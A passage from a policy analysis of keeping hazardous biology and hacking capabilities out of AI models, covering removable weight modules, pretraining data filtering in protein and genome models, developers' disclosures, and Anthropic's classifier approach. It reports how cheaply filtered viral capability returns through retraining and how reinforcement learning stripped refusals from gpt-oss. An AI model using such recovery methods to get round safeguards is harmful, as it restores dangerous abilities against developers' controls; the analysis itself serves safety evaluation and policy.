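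This is impressive, but a developer shouldn't expect the same gap in practice. With half the labels missing, absorption had much more to fix than it would after a filter that catches 98% of the hazardous text. The missing labels were also spread through every domain, so each module still had plenty of labelled examples to specialise on. If a classifier missed every virology paper in Chinese, the virology module might never learn to absorb them. Confinement probably helps most when a developer has good labels for some of a subject, knows it has missed more, and lacks the resources to look for the rest.

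### What confinement does to the case for never training

Before these methods, a developer could argue that keeping a capability for approved users required a second model, and that a few hundred virologists didn't justify the expense. With confinement, one training run produces a version with virology and a version without it. The expense of a second run is no longer much of a reason to leave the capability out entirely, at least at the model sizes tested so far. A developer that decides never to train it now needs a reason to withhold it even from approved users.

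The full version could still be stolen, or a vetted user could misuse it, and either risk is a possible reason not to train the capability at all. Another possible reason is that no legitimate use is worth the trouble, which is plausible for methods of making a pandemic virus more lethal but not for virology in general. The developer has to argue that one of these reasons applies to the particular capability.

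Theft is the easiest risk to quantify. Suppose approved virologists would save 20 lives a year with a module, and its theft would cause 400 expected deaths. Leaving aside other misuse, the module is worth training if the chance of theft is below 20 / 400, or 5% a year. If the developer estimates the chance at 8%, it should not train the module. But a module is a separate, fairly small set of weights, about 49 million in the 800-million-weight model, so the developer could keep it on a few well-guarded machines and off the servers that handle public requests. If that cut the chance of theft to 2%, training the module would be the better choice.

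The same separation helps inside the company. A developer that runs thousands of its own models as agents could leave the cybersecurity and virology modules out of nearly all of them, so that an agent that misbehaves has fewer dangerous capabilities to use. This works only if those capabilities are confined to the modules.

#### Where confinement may fail

The biggest doubt is whether deleting a module removes the capability it was meant to confine, and this doubt is greatest for skills. Roland and colleagues built their cybersecurity domain from research papers on security, networks and operating systems. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers. It probably would not stop a capable model from finding flaws in software, because the model's core was trained on ordinary code, which teaches that skill. Putting all code in the module would confine the skill, but the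 public version, with the module deleted, would be unable to program. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

The experiments also measure how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can help someone do. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for the WMDP benchmark to give meaningful results. They expect a model with its reserved weights deleted to be as vulnerable as one trained on filtered data when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

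Nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading commercial model. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights and trained on about 100 billion tokens, and Roland and colleagues warn that a production version would take considerable engineering and add complexity that developers may not want. The published tests also don't cover post-training. Reinforcement learning on hard scientific problems might leave virology knowledge in its module, or it might lead the core to reconstruct that knowledge. A developer could check by deleting the module from copies of the model saved before and after post-training, then testing both on virology. If the post-trained copy did much better, post-training would have moved part of the capability out of the module, so deleting the module would no longer remove all of it.

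## Biological design models: how cheaply removed knowledge returns

Unlike chatbots, which learn biology from text, biological design models learn from molecular data. Their developers' main safeguard has been to filter that data, which makes the models worse at tasks involving viruses and at almost nothing else. In the models that researchers have tested most thoroughly, undoing this effect costs less than $100 in computing.

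### What the models do, and why developers filter them

A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid. A *protein language model* trains on millions of these chains by predicting amino acids that have been hidden. To do that well, it must learn which combinations evolution allows, so it can also estimate whether a mutation would break a protein, or which parts of the chain touch once it folds. A *genome language model* learns from DNA in a similar way. One of them, Evo 2, trains by predicting the next letter of a genome, and *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares it to a chatbot for that reason.

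Researchers use biological design models to judge whether a mutation in a cancer gene is dangerous. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of that model's first year, also describes AI-designed bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that worked in the laboratory and might lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. If applied to a human virus, the same abilities could help a vaccine designer prepare for the next variant, but they could also help someone create that variant.

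These models are much smaller than leading chatbots, and developers usually publish their weights, so safeguards added after pretraining offer little protection. Filtering the pretraining data looked more durable. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing the weights.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

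ESM3-open is a downloadable protein model with 1.4 billion weights. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) describe filtering its training data as a precaution. Earlier work had found that a protein model's performance depends closely on how many similar sequences it trained on, so they removed 10.6 million sequences resembling proteins unique to viruses, or proteins from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Users can also steer ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function, and the team deleted 14% of these keywords because they related to viruses or toxins.

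To measure the effect of filtering, Hayes and colleagues trained a second model with the same amount of computation and no filtering. They used 28 laboratory datasets on how mutations affect viral proteins, ranked the mutations by each model's predictions and by the measurements, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Filtering lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17. A simple table of how often evolution swaps one amino acid for another, with no information about the particular virus, does about as well as the filtered model. On 189 datasets from other proteins, filtering lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.45.

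Filtering had less effect on predicting the shapes of viral proteins, where accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56 out of 1. Presumably the model had learned much of what it needed about folding from the proteins of other organisms.

Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, has up to 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers kept bacteriophages in the training data but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). Brixi, Durrant and colleagues write in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they wanted to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

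Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes badly. Its predictions did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in human viruses, and when testers tried to make it produce human viral proteins, the output was effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

### How much filtering removes

Nobody can say exactly how much Evo 2 lost, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training every model themselves, with and without viral proteins. They copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The full dataset had 49.5 million proteins. Each filter in this table also removes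 everything in the rows above it:

| What the filter excludes | Proteins removed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

They tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a chain touch in the folded protein. (At 3 billion weights they trained only an unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.)

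Excluding all viruses made the largest model worse at viral proteins on every task. Its loss on unseen viral proteins rose by 0.173, so the probability it typically gave to the right amino acid fell by about 16%. The correlation between its predictions and measured mutation effects fell by 0.124, and its accuracy at predicting contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by less than 0.01 at every model size, and the largest model's contact predictions slightly improved.

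Filtering reduced small models' performance very little, because even the unfiltered ones had learned little about viruses. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the benefit of scaling up (0.071 / 0.196), compared with 99% on non-viral mutations. The 36% figure comes from only 31 datasets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%.

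This is encouraging for filtering. The gap widened as the models grew, when it should have closed if larger models could easily infer the missing biology from other proteins. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in language models, as did Roland and colleagues. The gap in the protein models was also still growing when training stopped, after less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2, so filtering would probably hurt fully trained models more. The main weakness is that Maiwald and colleagues could do only one training run for each combination of size and filter.

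The filter's effect also varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the rise in the largest model's loss on viral proteins. This loss tended to rise most for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best. On mutations, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a developer mainly worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from the filter.

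### How to calculate the cost of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. They tested each model at intervals and counted it as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They calculated the computation as

C = (6N + 12Lsd) × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of retraining tokens, one per amino acid. 6N is a standard estimate of the operations needed to process one token and update the weights. The other term covers *attention*, the part of the network that compares positions in the chain. L is the number of layers, s is the maximum chain length and d is the width of each layer. In the largest model, attention increases the number of operations by less than a tenth.

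The largest model had recovered by the end of a run of 1.31 billion tokens. Ignoring attention, the run required about 6 × 3 billion parameters × 1.31 billion tokens, or 24 *exaFLOPs*, where one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations. An H100, a high-end AI chip, can in theory carry out 989 trillion operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assumed it would achieve 34% of that, so the run would take one chip about 20 hours and cost $79 at $4 an hour. The model had not recovered at the previous test, 14 exaFLOPs into the run, so the cost of recovery is between $47 and $79.

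In the table below, the two middle columns compare unfiltered models with models trained without any viruses. The costs are for the widest filter.

| Weights | Rise in viral loss | Change in correlation on viral mutations | Cost of recovering the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | $1 to $1.50 |
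| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47 to $79 |

Restoring a larger model takes more computation, partly because each token takes more to process. Larger models also start further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and they learn faster from each token, but not enough to make up for the wider gap. From 150 million to 650 million weights, the computation needed rose roughly twelvefold while the model grew about fourfold, so the number of tokens must have risen as well.

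It is less clear that this continued up to 3 billion weights. Each token takes 4.1 times as much compute at that size as at 650 million weights, so the same number of tokens would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14 to 24.

Much larger models might be expensive to restore. Restoring a filtered model the size of the largest ESM3, which has 98 billion weights, would cost about $2,600 if the cost rose in proportion to size, and about $84,000 if it rose with the square of size. From 150 million to 650 million weights, the cost rose at a rate between those two. Both figures are very long extrapolations, but even the higher one would not stop a company or a government.

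The table overstates the cost of recovery for the viruses people worry about most. Its figures for the 150- and 650-million-weight models come from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, on which performance took much longer to return than it did on human viruses. At 650 million weights, performance on officially controlled pathogens returned for about $4 to $6. Performance on influenza A and on other human viruses had returned by the first test, at a cost of at most $2.

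Recovery was close to complete. After the full retraining run, every model scored no more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at least 43 of 45 datasets of viral mutations. Retraining also made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

Some of the lost ability returned when Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. This training closed 63% of the model's original gap on viral mutations and 33% of the gap on a separate collection of viral datasets. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. But ranking mutations is evidently in part a general skill, and a filter can't remove that part without making the model worse at everything.

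### Retraining Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) had already run a similar test on Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, then measured its *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses held out of the retraining data, the median perplexity was 3.83 before retraining and 3.55 afterwards. A control model retrained on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained models was not statistically significant. The model retrained on human viruses may have learned something general about them, but its predictions were still close to random guessing.

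Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies, although none of them had trained on that virus. They calculated how often each model ranked a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen mutation of another kind. Neither the original Evo 2 nor the control did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model retrained on human viruses reached 59%, compared with 80% for a tool built for this task.

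On this task, therefore, a restored Evo 2 adds little to existing tools, though a single general model might help with many tasks that have no specialised tool. Black and colleagues may also have underestimated what retraining can restore. They had the resources to show the model only 4,096 letters at a time instead of a million, and they did not test whether it could design new sequences.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also studied Evo 2 and concluded that excluding the data was not a robust safeguard. They examined the model's internal activity as well as its output, and found that the filtered model contained some information about viral mutations before any retraining.

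### What the price leaves out

The $79 covers only chip time. An attacker also has to find and prepare suitable data, which is fairly easy for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Retraining the filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues takes about as little computing, but it requires the attacker to collect hazardous text.

The price also applies only to an attacker who knows how to retrain a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that chatbots can now help people remove the safeguards from open biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public and the weights are open.

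Coding agents may also weaken the obvious alternative of keeping the weights private. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, of whether agents can recreate a biological model from limited published information. If an agent can do this, an attacker could use it to get around the developer's access controls.

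The most important omission is the step from a better score to real harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model, and their results suggest that the step is large. On the viral datasets kept for the final comparisons, the unfiltered 3-billion-weight model had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the measurements. An attacker who restored the filtered model would therefore have a rather poor predictor of viral mutations, and would still have to make a virus and get it to work.

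Low average scores are only partly reassuring, however. Black and colleagues point out that failure matters much less in misuse than in medicine. An attacker loses little if a design fails, but a vaccine that doesn't work can do great damage. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something new and viable could be more dangerous than one with better average scores.

Filtering the training data of an open biological model is still worthwhile, because it barely reduces non-viral performance and stops people who would use the model without modifying it. A vaccine laboratory that needs the missing ability can restore it as cheaply as an attacker can. But because restoring it is so cheap, filtering is a poor justification for publishing the weights. If viral design ability would be too dangerous to release publicly, the developer has to keep the model on its own servers, or someone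 has to control access to the viral data.

### The case for controlling the data

Filtering fails as a lasting safeguard because users can train the model on the removed data. The filter would be much harder to undo if users couldn't get that data and the model couldn't work out the missing biology from other viruses. Maiwald and colleagues have direct evidence on whether a model can do this. When they excluded only some virus families from the 650-million-weight models' training data, performance fell mainly on those families and stayed about the same on the rest. The apparent exceptions were mostly families with few test proteins, where the measurements were noisy.

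This strengthens the case for the tiered data controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. If a government restricted data on a few dangerous viral families, models trained without that data would remain weak on those families and lose little elsewhere in virology. The restriction could also be narrow, since excluding only the families that infect humans raised the viral loss by 0.102, while the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins and raised it by 0.161.

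Data on a virus's close relatives may undermine a narrow restriction. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that retraining Evo 2 on related viruses for less than an hour on one H100 improved its predictions for a type it had never seen. The viruses that Black and colleagues held back may also have had fairly close relatives among the 110, because the team merged only genomes that were more than 99% alike. These findings are compatible with Maiwald and colleagues' if models generalise well within a family and badly between families. A rule that restricted one virus and left its relatives public would then achieve very little, so regulators should consider restrictions that cover whole families.

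Even a rule for whole families could leave most viral research unaffected. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying the diversity of viruses that was deliberately trained on viral proteins. The paper judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Restricting data on human viruses would therefore have removed few viruses from that model's training data. The restriction would affect vaccine designers far more because they study human viruses, so they would need a way to get approved access.

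Maiwald and colleagues took all the sequences in these experiments from public sources, so it is too late for data controls to restrict those sequences. Controls could still cover data on newly discovered viruses and new measurements of what mutations do.

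## What developers have chosen, and the dispute over cost

Most companies that build general language models reveal little about whether they use any of these methods. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have both described removing hazardous material from the training data of a downloadable model, and both measured the effect. Anthropic mainly leaves the knowledge in and screens requests. Its reasons for doing so have led to a dispute over whether the benefits of filtering justify the loss of useful science.

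### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company screened the training data with the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material it had built for GPT-4o, and that it used only about half as much of several biology datasets.

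Before the release, Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, attacked the larger model to see how dangerous someone else could make it. They assumed an attacker who has skilled engineers and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability.

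They then trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser. The training data included the WMDP questions and a set of laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. For hacking, they used puzzles from public competitions.

The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level, on every in-house biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1, a downloadable Chinese model, by three to five points. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this retraining.

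This is the kind of evidence the irreversibility rule requires, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But gpt-oss passed because it was not a very capable model. The same attack on a leading model from late 2026 would start from a much higher level of capability.

It is less clear whether the changes to the data helped. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data, unlike that of gpt-oss, had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing and tested them on biology. gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no substantial effect.

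This result is not evidence that filtering fails, because half of a large biology collection is still a lot of biology to train on. As a rough guide, in the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted, cutting the training data of a model with 100 billion weights from 2 trillion tokens to 1 trillion raises its loss by only about 0.03. Wallace and colleagues also name no difference in data between the two models other than the halving, so the comparison can't show what the reused weapons filters achieved.

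### What other developers disclose

A claim has circulated online that Anthropic filtered weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, its leading model of May 2025, hoping to avoid the need for stronger safeguards. In the system card's description of the training data, Anthropic mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and classification. Classification could equally refer to a filter for weapons-related text or for spam.

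The test results don't show whether Anthropic filtered the model's training data. Anthropic reports that the model had "mixed performance" on dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. This could happen if a filter missed some of the material, or if an unfiltered model had ordinary gaps in its knowledge.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but close enough to the limit that Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Any weapons filter Anthropic may have used did not make it confident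 enough to go without those safeguards.

Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, in almost the same words.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a downloadable model with 501 billion weights. Reflection describes pretraining filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future. Beam's safeguards against weapons requests therefore come mostly from post-training. On Reflection's own tests, the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Wallace and colleagues have shown how completely further training can remove refusals like these.

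Reflection nevertheless rates Beam's effect on the risk from biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open models. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of laboratory knowledge in molecular biology, one of several in Reflection's biology assessment. That is well above the 33% typical of an expert, but only eighth among 13 models. Reflection's reasoning is again the marginal-risk argument, which every developer on that list could make except the one whose model scored highest.

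### Moonshot's attempt to withhold hacking skill

In October 2026 Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model with about 3 trillion weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep general programming skill. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

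The share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The removal probably came too late to do more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) likewise concludes that the two share the same base. If so, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and Moonshot could remove data only from the later stages. Rathi and Radford found that a filter started 40% of the way through pretraining was already about ten times less effective. Starting earlier might have lowered the hacking score further, though ordinary code would still have taught the model a good deal about hacking.

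Moonshot published a before-and-after comparison for hacking, which Anthropic did not do for Claude Opus 4.7. Measuring how much the removal reduced programming ability would also require programming scores for the versions with and without the measures. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's test of long programming tasks, up from Kimi K3's 55.95%, so the removal didn't stop it from improving, but the version without the measures might have improved more.

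Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, the level of cyber capability it will publish rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger. The company may also have had a legal motive, since a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws.

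*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk. It also reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A delay requires no filter and gives defenders time to fix their software, but anyone who downloads the weights afterwards still gets the whole capability.

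### Why Anthropic prefers classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei first said that filtering is appealing because, if a model lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject, nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly about weapons, Wei said, the models' abilities in those areas fell only slightly. Removing more gave mixed results. Further research might have improved the results, but it would probably have meant removing text on a very broad range of biology and chemistry and making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei was not convinced the reduction in risk would be worth it.

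Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. A model that can find and understand the missing papers doesn't need to remember them. Anthropic had also tried filtering the data that teaches this kind of research, but that didn't give it enough assurance.

Anthropic therefore favours classifiers that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It trains them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks and plans to keep updating its defences, which is much easier than training a new model. The classifiers aren't meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

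To stop a filtered model from looking up the information that was filtered out, the developer has to monitor its searches and answers. Monitoring good enough to do that may also be enough to protect an unfiltered model, in which case the filter adds nothing.

Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons. The balance could differ for material with little beneficial use, or for papers that explain how developers monitor and contain their own AI systems.

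### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the explanation but said people shouldn't change their minds about filtering until they could see the evidence. Wei had not said how much harmless biology the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, or whether the filter was a simple list of words or something more careful. It was unclear whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks, or even whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

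O'Brien also thought Wei might be overestimating how much filtering would harm science. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss in harmless knowledge. Removing documents without replacing them, or replacing them with unrelated text, would make the loss look larger than it has to be.

Scientists could also have a separate model. O'Brien suggested that a developer train one model on filtered data and split it into two versions. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other version further on the removed text and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. This would confine most of the loss to people who rarely need the knowledge.

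Finally, O'Brien argued that developers of downloadable models cannot rely on classifiers as a backup. Anthropic can choose them only because it runs its models on its own servers.

### Where the evidence points

The public evidence on narrow filters is mixed. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, filtering cut a weak model's margin over guessing by only a third, and Moonshot's partial removal of hacking data had a modest effect. But in tests that hid the answer choices, O'Brien and colleagues' filters lowered scores on dual-use biology to roughly the level of guessing, though only in models with 6.9 billion weights.

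The quality of the filter matters a great deal, as O'Brien suspected. Rathi and Radford's token filter worked far better than their document filter. Without knowing which kind of filter Anthropic tried, nobody can tell whether its disappointing results reflect a limit of filtering or a poor filter.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much filtering hinders science. O'Brien's evidence that the loss is small comes from exam questions in general biology, while Wei is worried about the effect on models that help professional researchers. A filtered model could keep its exam score and still be much worse at designing an experiment. A developer could find out by giving working biologists a filtered and an unfiltered model for a month each, without telling them which was which, and comparing how much they got done.

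Separate versions would reduce that drawback, but they may be more expensive to produce than O'Brien's proposal suggests. As a rough indication, Reflection pretrained its Beam model in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 chips of the same type, which took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining.

Suppose a developer with a similar budget removes 8.4% of its corpus, as O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter did. Teaching that text to a second version for scientists would cost about 8% as much as pretraining, and repeating the reinforcement learning would cost at least 170% as much, raising the total bill by about two thirds. The developer could avoid most of this increase by giving the second version a shorter round of post-training. A removable module such as GRAM would save even more if it still worked after large-scale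 reinforcement learning, which nobody has shown.

Wei was right that models would increasingly look things up, and O'Brien now largely agrees. *Deep Ignorance* had played down the danger on the grounds that anyone who can give a model a search tool could do the search without the model. By autumn 2026 O'Brien thought this was a mistake that came from having the chatbots of 2025 in mind. O'Brien can program without help, but gets far more done by having AI agents run experiments around the clock. A person with some training in biology might likewise gain a lot from agents that find, compare and apply papers the person could have read alone.

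Filtering can still help on a hosted model, because classifiers sometimes fail. If a classifier misses 2% of dangerous requests, and a filter makes half of the resulting answers useless, only 1% of dangerous requests get useful help. The filter's effect would also remain if someone stole the weights. But the benefit shrinks as the model gets better at searching, and a developer has to weigh it against whatever the filter takes away from honest users. For a hosted model with good classifiers, Wei's conclusion seems reasonable, at least until someone shows that a better filter takes little away from researchers.

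O'Brien's point about downloadable models has held up well. The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks, so only its ability limited the damage it could do. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

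But for such models, the lack of classifiers is a better argument for withholding the weights than for trusting a filter. O'Brien now holds a similar view and worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. Attackers can retrain a filtered model or put the missing papers in its prompt, and O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. On this view, companies that want to keep publishing weights urgently need to invest in methods that survive retraining.

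### Models that have never seen the bad examples

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising the material that was removed. The best evidence comes from research on toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different selections of text. Filtering out toxic text made models write less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. Removing the *least* toxic text instead made models better at identifying toxicity.

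*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason. The researchers trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. In models trained on more 4chan text, toxicity was easier to distinguish from other features in the activations. The researchers then pushed the activations away from toxicity as the models generated text. With this change, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

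Filtering out weapons knowledge might leave a model unable to recognise a weapons request. One good reply is that dangerous science is easier to recognise than abuse, because it has its own vocabulary. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, apparently by refusing whatever looked unfamiliar.

The other reply is that a separate model can screen questions. A developer can train a classifier on everything, including hazardous text, restrict its output to "allow" or "block", and leave that text out of the training data for the model that talks to users. This works only when the models run on the developer's own servers. It also doesn't help with filters like Reflection's for sexual or abusive content, because the developer usually wants the model itself to handle those subjects sensibly. The toxicity findings are a good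 reason to filter that content lightly.

### A tool for censors

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) object on political grounds that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship, because a filter can remove either instructions for a bomb or the history of a massacre. Of the methods they compare, filtering the pretraining data is the hardest to carry out but makes the deepest change. A model can't report an event that was missing from its pretraining data unless someone supplies the information later.

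Ball and Hackemann cite press reports from 2024 that Chinese companies filter politically "problematic" material out of their training data and compile lists of banned keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models on approved content. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has passed through government censors.

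Research on removing virology from training data adds little to what these governments can already do. Keyword lists are old technology, and training a model to refuse political questions costs far less than filtering a corpus. Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They ask for competition between models, better auditing, public education, and researchers who think about how others could use their methods. Filtering is also a rather poor way to censor a downloadable model or contain a dangerous one, because anyone who has the missing text can train the model on it.

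The objection is stronger for hosted models, which most people use. When a model refuses, users at least learn that there is something it won't discuss. If the developer has filtered the subject out, the model may give a vague or wrong answer, and users can't tell whether the gap is deliberate.

Disclosure would help with this, but developers currently disclose far too little. A phrase like "data cleaning and filtering methods" could describe the removal of duplicate pages, weapons research or a country's recent history. A developer that filters could name the subjects it removed, state what share of the corpus they made up, and let outside auditors inspect a sample of the removed documents, all without publishing the dangerous text. If auditors found newspaper articles among the removed virology papers, they would know that someone had also used the filter for another purpose.

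## Working through a decision

Wei and O'Brien reached different answers largely because Wei was considering hosted models and O'Brien was considering downloadable ones. A developer can work through eight steps to find out which answer fits its model. It should finish them before pretraining, because filtering is much less effective if it starts later.

### The eight steps

1. Name the capability and the actor. "Biology risk" is too vague to filter or test. "Helping someone with a biology degree make an influenza virus more transmissible" covers both the task and the person. The definition is good enough if two experts, working separately, sort 100 sample tasks into forbidden and allowed and agree on at least 90. If they keep disagreeing about ordinary vaccine work, the definition needs more work.

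2. Forecast the hazard. The forecast can be rough, provided every figure in its plausible range leads to the same decision. It has failed if an early checkpoint scores outside the range, and the developer should then pause the run and redo it.

3. Test whether the capability can be separated from useful ones, by training small models with and without the material. At the chip prices that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, two models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $150,000. The hazardous score should stay near guessing as the models grow, including on written answers, while neighbouring subjects lose no more than the usual variation between runs. The test has failed if the hazardous score climbs along with general ability, or if a search tool restores most of it.

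4. Compare the four options by having the same attackers try the same task on a filtered model, a model with its module deleted, an unlearned model and a gated one. The removable module may not be available in practice. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no production Claude model uses GRAM and that the company is not sure any ever will. A developer that compares filtering only with having no safeguards has skipped this step.

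5. Estimate the recovery cost. UK AISI considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, the other being careful selection of training data. Auditors should retrain the model with larger and larger budgets until they succeed, because a string of failures gives only a lower limit. They should also record how long it took them to collect the text, since the computing is cheap. If an outsider later restores the capability for far less, the estimate was wrong.

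6. Weigh the harm against the cost, using the formula below. The result is solid if it stays the same when each estimate moves across its plausible range. If it depends on one number that only the product team can supply, someone else should check that number.

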